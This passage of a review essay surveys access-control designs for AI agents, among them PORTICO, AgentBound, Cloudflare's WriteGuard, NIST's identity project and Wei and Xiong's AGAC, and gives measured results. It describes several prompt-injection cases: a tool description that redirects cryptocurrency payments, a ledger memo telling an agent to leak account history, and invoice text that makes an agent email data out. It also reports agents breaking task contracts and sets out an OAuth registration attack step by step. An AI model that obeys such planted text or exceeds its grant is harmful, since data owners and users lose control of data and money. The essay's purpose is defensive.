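The systems above mainly control whether a permission fits the call. A permission can also fit when an agent receives it and become dangerous later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built PORTICO to take back a coding agent's temporary permissions once it has finished the subtask that needed them. In his main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and then has to change a second:

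1. A contract, written beforehand, lets the agent edit the first file and says that it may ask for the second.
2. The agent asks, and PORTICO gives it a handle, an opaque token for that file.
3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handle and removes it from the options shown to the model.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

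PORTICO accepts only events it can trust, such as the result of a test it ran itself, so an agent can't end or extend a permission by saying that it has or hasn't finished.

To isolate the effect of cancelling permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. With Qwen3-Coder 30B as the model, both completed all ten runs. Each agent then tried to reread the file it no longer needed. The copy allowed this all ten times, and PORTICO never did. Six attempts to make a forbidden change with an old handle had the same result. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it did not measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions in practice.

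PORTICO also provides a rare measurement of how an agent performs when it needs more permissions partway through a job, as with Alice's purchase order. In tasks designed to need temporary permissions, an agent with only its starting permissions succeeded 21 per cent of the time. When it could ask for more, it completed 161 of 185 runs. An agent with a fixed list of allowed tools completed 180, but it had access to the extra files from the start. The 21 per cent isn't typical of coding work, since the tasks were chosen for this difficulty, but it shows that a narrow grant can often fail if there is no way to extend it.

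In another set of 85 runs, with tempting files left within reach, agents with full access broke the contract every time, while agents under PORTICO never did. The same contract set PORTICO's limits and defined what counted as a violation, which makes the zero less impressive. On 14 tasks in real open-source projects, every set-up, including full access, completed all the work without violations, so these tasks could not show a safety gain. In a further 42 combinations of real-project task and model set-up, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never took permissions back completed all 42. Some contracts had ended a permission too early, and some models failed to ask again.

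PORTICO's handles are capabilities, but PORTICO looks each one up in its own records before allowing a call. A Cedar policy that consulted the same records could refuse the same calls, so the experiment supports ending permissions promptly under either model. Doing so was easier in the experiment because passing tests are a fairly reliable sign that a coding subtask is over. The file store gets no comparable signal when helper 2 finishes with purchase order 31, so Alice's company would probably have to rely on a short expiry time.

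### Confining the tools

A tool may also be malicious. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's permissions, which is a clear case of ambient authority. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) requires each server to declare the permissions it needs, much as an Android app does, and runs it in a container that blocks everything else. These permissions are fixed for each program and don't depend on who is asking or for what task, so AgentBound isn't really attribute-based or capability-based, although the paper calls the permissions capabilities.

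In AgentBound's tests, one server posed as a Google Maps tool and secretly sent requests to a different address. AgentBound blocked this because the server had declared only Google's address. It blocked the attacks by eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and some of the attacks by a ninth. It couldn't stop the other five, including a clock server whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The clock server did nothing forbidden, because the agent would make the payment with another tool it was allowed to use.

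The container added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to server startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. The servers needed no changes. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks agents completed, so the practical effect of a wrong declaration is unknown.

The researchers measured how often declarations were wrong. Language models wrote them for 296 popular servers, with a reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent. That figure is based on only 21 developers' verdicts, 17 of which were acceptances, although the researchers sent declarations to the developers of 96 servers. Two of the researchers also wrote their own declarations for 48 servers, and the models' versions matched exactly for 28. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would break a server's legitimate functions but wouldn't give an attacker anything extra.

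Lists of forbidden actions fail more dangerously, by allowing actions they should block. Rashidi's review of 39 papers describes a study of 1,709 lists of banned commands published on GitHub. An automated tool found ways around 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them, depending on the kind of bypass. Rashidi also notes that every enforcement mechanism in the review is designed for honest policy authors and does not address their mistakes. None of the access-control papers deals with agents that take harmless but unrequested actions, which one study observed at rates of up to 17.1 per cent.

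### Capsicum and seL4

Capabilities have a longer record as a way to confine ordinary programs. In 2010, Robert Watson and colleagues presented Capsicum and used it to isolate parts of the Chromium web browser with about 100 lines of code. Chromium's Windows version needed more than 22,000 lines for the same purpose. The comparison makes Capsicum look slightly better than it is, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes, and most programs aren't built that way.

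The network-monitoring program tcpdump needed only a few new lines to run in a sandbox, but it then couldn't look up the names of the computers it was monitoring, because a standard library did this by opening files and connections that the sandbox no longer allowed. The developers had to find another route for those requests. An agent has the same problem when it needs access that nobody granted in advance, but its needs can keep changing, whereas tcpdump's stay the same once a programmer has found them.

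The evidence for seL4 is stronger but more specialised. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The whole effort took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel's capabilities prevent programs from reading or changing what they shouldn't. In a US military research programme, Boeing put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional attackers given control of one part of its mission computer couldn't break into the rest.

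Neither Capsicum nor seL4 replaced ordinary permissions. FreeBSD still includes Capsicum, and several of its standard programs use it, but Linux never adopted the version that Google engineers proposed in 2014. A foundation has looked after seL4 since 2020, and seL4's users mostly build specialised devices such as aircraft and vehicles. Companies already had user accounts, groups and tools for reviewing them. Existing software also opens files by name, so developers have to rewrite or wrap it before it can work with capabilities. AgentBound avoids this problem by using containers, which may be why it could run other people's servers unmodified.

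These results show that software can enforce capabilities very reliably, but they don't help with deciding which capabilities an agent should get.

### Servers without basic checks

Many agent tools have no access control. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed live remote MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which Wei and Xiong cite. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidates, then contacted each one to check whether it behaved like an MCP server. Of the 7,973 that did, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) exposed their tools without authentication, 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or key.

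The risk may be smaller than the first figure suggests. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers found flaws in all 119 OAuth servers they tested, 325 in total, but these servers weren't a random sample. They tested only servers where a new client program could register itself automatically, because registering by hand would have taken too long. They also left out 316 servers that they couldn't reach because of strict company access controls, and these may well have been better protected. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6 per cent of the tested servers, so the result can't be extended to servers without automatic registration.

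The commonest kind of flaw is still serious. In one version, an attack works like this:

1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the server's genuine login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

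*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined 414 servers more closely and found that 380 lacked OAuth. Some of these used fixed tokens instead, but the tokens were often predictable or empty. In a larger group of 640 servers, the paper counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands for anyone who connected.

Many servers therefore lack the reliable information about requesters that attribute-based control needs. A rule that only finance agents may read invoices is useless if the server never checks who is calling. Capabilities don't need a directory of callers, but an open server doesn't check for tokens either. The fixed keys on 2,312 servers illustrate the risk when tokens are easy to issue and nobody limits what they permit. A key that works for every tool until someone replaces it has the weaknesses of a bearer token and few of a capability's benefits.

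Better tokens wouldn't prevent the registration attack. The server issues a genuine token to the attacker's program, so proof of possession would only tie the token to the attacker's key. A narrow, short-lived token would reduce the damage, as would a policy that checked each request and, for example, blocked exports of the whole customer database. It is more urgent to verify who is registering and to show users where their approval will be sent.

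### What companies run

The most detailed public account of a company controlling its own agents' tool calls is *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, and it describes a simpler system than any of the research systems. Cloudflare lets its internal agents make changes through 27 MCP servers, all of which began as read-only. Each tool has one of four risk levels and a switch that turns it on or off. An agent can read a proposed code change and comment on it under a label that identifies the agent. Cloudflare has switched off the tool for merging the change because it wants a person to do that.

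Cloudflare's WriteGuard uses a coarse attribute-based policy, based mainly on the tool's risk level. Agents keep the permissions of the employees who use them. Cloudflare considered and rejected separate agent accounts because they would create a second set of permissions to manage and make it less clear which person was responsible. Instead, WriteGuard adds the agent's session to the record, which partly addresses the OpenID Foundation's concern about borrowed identities.

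Roe-Meschke and Johnson introduce WriteGuard with an imaginary engineer, Joe, whose agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. They give updating a ticket as an example of a "contained write", which WriteGuard normally allows and records. WriteGuard would have let Joe's colleagues find the responsible agent quickly, but the agent could still have closed the tickets unless someone had switched off the tool it used. They report no figures on errors or attacks prevented. Cloudflare is now offering the system to customers in a private trial.

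In December 2025, Amazon announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway, as part of its AgentCore platform. Public accounts of companies using signed capability chains such as zCaps or UCANs for their agents are much harder to find. The reason may have more to do with the systems companies already own than with which design is safer, since a policy gateway works with existing logins, while a capability chain often requires changes to the service that receives it.

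Deployed identity systems also leave part of the problem unsolved. Surapani and colleagues require that every important action by an agent be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements from the user's request to the final effect. Cloudflare's agents do well on traceability, but they have the employee's full permissions, minus a few disabled tools, and those permissions only loosely match what the employee asked for.

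## How do current designs combine attributes and capabilities?

WriteGuard leaves Cloudflare's agents with most of an employee's permissions, but the company has also published a design that gives agents much narrower permissions. Silverlock describes this design, the Agent Access Model, in which a system fixes an agent's permissions when its task starts and can only reduce them afterwards. Three other recent proposals also combine attributes with something like a capability. A NIST project starts from agents' identities, DIF suggests putting Cedar policies inside capability chains, and Wei and Xiong propose a formal model in which permissions cover the consequences of a tool call instead of the tool.

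| | Where authority comes from | What travels with a request | What the system looks up | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST's project** | the organisation's policies | a token that identifies the agent | policies and attributes | administrators and the token server |
| **Agent Access Model** | a task template, limited by what the user and the agent service may do | a short-lived credential for one task | the task's current limits | resource owners at launch, then the system during the task |
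| **DIF's suggestion** | the resource owner's first grant | a signed chain with its conditions | facts that the conditions mention, and revocations | every holder |
| **Wei and Xiong's model** | a grant for one task | a credential with the grant's terms, and labels on data | what each tool can do, and the remaining budget | every holder |

### NIST's identity project

The first row is partly an interpretation, because NIST has not chosen a design. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists six standards that a demonstration project might use, including OAuth and SPIFFE but no capability format such as zCap or UCAN. It describes only NGAC, the attribute-based standard that grew out of NIST's own work, as "suitable for agentic systems". Its reasons, for which it cites no tests, are that events can update NGAC's policies, that delegation is built in, and that NGAC supports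 least privilege.

NGAC's delegation could let Alice's main agent add a link for helper 2 to the company's policy graph, but a supplier couldn't check the link because it has no access to that graph. The project avoids this problem for now by covering only agents inside an enterprise. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, the case where signed chains have their clearest advantage.

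NIST's later advice comes closer to a hybrid. According to *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a summary of NIST's August post by the privacy-software vendor Captain Compliance, each agent should have its own identity and short-lived tokens tied to a key, with a grant that fits the business task. Two additions to OAuth would help: Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe a particular action instead of a broad scope, and transaction tokens carry context down a chain of calls so that rights can shrink along the way. The vendor mixes in its own opinions, so the emphasis may not be NIST's. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

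The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has since released a summary of them and opened an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has not yet published the planned practice guide, which would document example systems built from commercial products.

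### Permissions that only shrink

In the Agent Access Model, each agent's credential identifies the agent, the person it works for and the task. The harness, the software that runs the agent and relays its tool calls, holds the matching key, so the model never receives it. For each tool call, a decision point looks up the task's limits.

The harness also has to prevent the request from changing between the check and the call. An OAuth token's DPoP signature doesn't cover a request's contents, so it wouldn't reveal a changed recipient. The harness therefore finalizes the whole request, including the recipient, before the check and then sends exactly that request.

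The most distinctive part is what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions after an agent reads protected data. In his example, a finance team's agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night:

1. At launch, the system combines an approved template with the permissions of whoever started the task. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a result to the finance team's channel.
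2. The agent fetches the report. Policy classifies it as protected, so the harness holds it back from the model until the system has removed access to the processor and its support desk.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network blocks that too.
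4. The agent submits its result in a fixed format with statuses and totals but no free text. A trusted program stores the result and returns an identifier. The agent can post only the result with that identifier, and only to the finance channel.

Opening a support case was within the agent's original permissions, so a fixed grant would have allowed the leak. The ratchet resembles Fides's labels, but it restricts the whole task instead of tracking each value. This makes it simpler, and it requires no changes to an ordinary mail server or support desk, but it is also cruder because it can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate support request.

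The finance example has this problem. The support operation exists to handle exceptions, but the agent would discover most exceptions by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer open a case. Somebody would have to start a new task, which would inherit the restrictions on the protected data unless an authorised step lowered its classification. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block harmless work and that data could still leak through a compromised destination, a loose output format or a connection that the system doesn't control. The paper reports no measurements of how often any of this happens.

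The model also assumes that each task has one source of authority, fixed before the task starts. If an agent saves an answer derived from Alice's data and later gives it to Bob, it may reveal something Bob isn't allowed to know. Silverlock doesn't claim to solve this problem, and identifies no widely deployed system that solves it from start to finish.

Google's Beyond Zero, which Valente and Zalewski described in May 2026, also makes a separate decision about each action. Silverlock explains that Google uses a reasoning engine for each decision, while the Agent Access Model first reduces the number of actions that need a decision. A company could use both. A reasoning engine might allow helper 2 to open purchase order 31 because it has a good reason to do so, and the Agent Access Model's fixed limits would contain the damage if that decision were wrong. Those limits seem necessary because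 the attributes inferred by models were so unstable in MetaPermit's tests.

### Policies inside a capability

DIF considers Cedar and capability chains almost exact complements. Cedar has a rich language for conditions but no signed grant that one agent can hand to another. Capability formats provide such grants but offer few ways to express conditions. zCap reserves a place for caveats, but nobody uses it in practice. UCAN defines a syntax for conditions but no shared vocabulary, and KYA-OS standardises only an expiry time and a maximum amount.

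DIF therefore suggests two jobs for Cedar. It can decide which capabilities a resource owner should give to an authenticated person or agent at the start of a chain. It can also express the caveats in later links, so that analysis tools can check that no link relaxes its parent's conditions. For helper 2, the main agent might attach this caveat, in simplified Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
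unless {
    resource.kind == "invoice" &&
    [5, 6, 7, 8].contains(resource.number) &&
    context.time < 10:08
};
```

The file store would evaluate this together with the policies from earlier links. Adding a "forbid" rule can never widen access, but this one has the same weakness as the earlier payroll rule. If a file in the invoice folder has no "kind", Cedar ignores the caveat, and helper 2 gets whatever the main agent's broader link allows. A macaroon is safer here because a service rejects a request if it can't confirm every caveat.

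DIF also mentions adding narrower "permit" rules, but these don't restrict anything if the file store evaluates all the rules together, since one broad "permit" is enough to allow a request. The file store could instead evaluate each link separately and require every link to allow the request:

allow(request) = allow₀(request) AND allow₁(request) AND allow₂(request)

An error in a link's "permit" rule would then cause a refusal, and no link could add to its parent's permissions. The analysis tools would still help catch mistakes before an agent starts work. DIF warns that the more a condition can refer to, the easier it is to write a restriction that has no effect.

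Richer caveats also make a capability less self-contained. A supplier can interpret a list of four file names without further information, but to apply the caveat above, it has to know what "kind" means and where to look it up.

According to DIF, no current Cedar deployment offers this kind of portable grant. DIF's closest case study is Clawdrey Hepburn, an autonomous AI agent whose embedded Cedar engine checks every action. One policy lets the agent follow only the social-media accounts its operator follows. The policy limits only that agent, which has no signed part of it to pass to a helper.

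### Grants that cover effects

Wei and Xiong's model, AGAC, grants permissions for effects, such as "may disclose this summary to Bob", rather than for tools, such as "may use the mail service". An effect consists of an action, a resource and, where relevant, recipients and an amount. Each tool needs an effect contract, a signed list of every effect a given call could have, including those on third parties.

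A grant γ contains a set *C* of permitted effects, along with conditions such as an expiry time or a required approval. Let π be the agent's plan, κ(*c*) the effect contract for a call *c*, and σ a record of what the task has already done. Then Permit(π, γ, σ) is true only if all of these hold:

- The plan's estimated effects are all in *C*.
- κ(*c*) ⊆ *C* for every call *c* in the plan.
- The agent has met the grant's obligations, and the labels on its data allow each disclosure.
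- The system can reserve any money or other limited quantity that the plan needs, according to σ.

The system checks the first two conditions at different times, even though the plan's estimated effects are just the combined effects of its calls. It checks the plan before work begins and whenever the plan changes, then checks each call again just before it runs, using the contract for the tool's current version.

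Checking the plan helps in the earlier case, where an agent could write a report either locally or with an outside analysis service. If the grant doesn't allow disclosure to the service, the system offers the local plan first. It presents the plan that uses the service as a request for more authority and specifies the extra disclosure.

The paper proves five results about this model:

| Result | Main assumptions |
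|---|---|
| **Delegation never adds permissions** | every enforcement point verifies signed grants and applies the permit rule |
| **Data can't widen a grant** | grants and effect contracts arrive through a signed channel, separate from what the model reads |
| **Every effect that occurs is one the grant allows** | effect contracts are complete, and no effect bypasses the checks |
| **A task can't exceed its budget** | one shared ledger checks and reserves amounts in a single step, and recognises retries |
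| **Restrictions survive between systems** | each system passes on labels and conditions without changing their meaning |

The proofs take a few lines each. For the third result, any effect that occurs is in the tool's contract, and the contract is within the grant, so the effect is within the grant. Making the assumptions true is harder. Wei and Xiong admit that contracts for other companies' services are "assembled, not proven". If a mail service quietly began sending copies to an archiving company, its contract would be wrong and the guarantee would fail without warning.

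The budget result is probably the most useful, because signed chains can't provide it by themselves. If all three helpers hold the right to send Bob one message, the ledger lets only the first helper send. The limit applies to each task separately, so someone who splits a job into ten tasks gets ten budgets unless the company also keeps a total for each person.

Hidden text in the data can't add an outside address to the grant, but it can still influence what the agent does within the grant or stop it from finishing its task.

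The model also treats disclosures and payments as irreversible, and requires fresh human approval and separation of duties before permitting them. On a strict reading, Alice couldn't authorise her one-page email to Bob without involving a second person.

Wei and Xiong mapped 55 recent systems onto their model and found that none covers all five of its parts (grants, plans, delegation, data flow and state). They write that "we do not yet measure its deployed operation", and they do not estimate the overhead of running it.

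### Alice's job in a hybrid

Most parts of the following hypothetical system come from these designs. Suppose Alice's company has a template for checking invoices. The template allows a task to read one folder and any purchase orders that the accounting system links to those invoices, download exchange rates from a public website, and send one report to one colleague.

- **10:00, launch.** Alice picks the folder and names Bob. A Cedar policy checks that she works in finance and may read the folder. The launcher then signs capabilities for the main agent that expire at 10:15, and a separate signer holds the agents' keys. The main agent downloads the exchange rates.
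- **10:03, delegation.** The main agent starts its helpers. Through the signer, it gives helper 2 a link for invoices 5 to 8 that expires at 10:08. The launcher takes no part in this.
- **10:04, first read.** Helper 2 asks for invoice 7. The file store checks the chain and its own current rules, which can still block a file that the company has just restricted. The harness holds the invoice back until the system has closed access to the exchange-rate website for all four agents.
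- **10:05, purchase order.** Helper 2 needs purchase order 31. The main agent has a capability for linked orders, so it signs a link for this one. The file store confirms in the accounting system that order 31 belongs to invoice 7. Planted text therefore can't open an unrelated order.
- **10:06, attack.** Helper 3 passes on the hidden instruction in invoice 9. The main agent tries to email the folder to an outside address, but the signer has no capability for that. The network blocks a direct connection.
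- **10:07, report.** The main agent submits a status and a total for each invoice in a fixed format. A trusted program passes the report to the mail service, which sends it to Bob and cancels the capability.
- **10:08 and 10:15, expiry.** The helpers' capabilities expire, followed by the main agent's. Nobody has to delete an account or a list entry.

The fixed format stops the main agent from pasting the invoices into its report. But it accepts any number as a total, so the text in invoice 9 could still make the agent report a false total. Whoever wrote the template has also decided in advance that its users may share these totals with colleagues who, like Bob, can't open the folder.

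### What combining them costs

A hybrid has more parts to build, configure and defend than either model alone. The Agent Access Model has six main components. Wei and Xiong's architecture needs a service that issues grants, a planner, a registry of effect contracts, a keeper of credentials and a ledger, plus enforcement points in five kinds of location. An attacker who stole the signing key for a service's effect contracts could forge them until someone revoked the key.

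Some of these parts also depend on each other. Silverlock wants the harness and the network to fail independently, so that a bug in one doesn't defeat both. But both rely on the same service for the task's policy and the ratchet's current state, so agents have to stop when that service is unavailable (it must "fail closed"). In Alice's hybrid, an outage at 10:04 would stop all four agents, even if the file store were working and every chain were valid. The company would lose much of the advantage of checking capabilities offline. It could limit this loss by leaving the ratchet out of tasks that have no way to send data anywhere.

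Commercial interests may also influence the choice of parts. Cloudflare sells network and computing services, and Silverlock notes that such a platform can host the credentials, the tool checks, the outgoing traffic and the ratchet. But the model doesn't depend on Cloudflare's products or on any one protocol. Cedar comes from Amazon, which sells a gateway that uses it. Contributors to DIF's draft include people from Dock Labs, an identity business, and Kyndryl, an IT services firm. NIST has no product to sell, but it plans to build its examples from commercial products and is looking for technology companies to work with. Wei and Xiong work at a Chinese research academy and a university.

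Someone also has to write the templates. Helper 2 could open purchase order 31 only because the template's author had expected invoices to refer to purchase orders. Silverlock proposes using the logs to improve templates. If a permission goes unused through many successful runs, the system suggests removing it. If work repeatedly fails when the same permission is refused, the system may suggest adding it. A person has to approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency. Changes apply only to later runs, so they help with recurring tasks such as a nightly reconciliation, but not with one-off requests.
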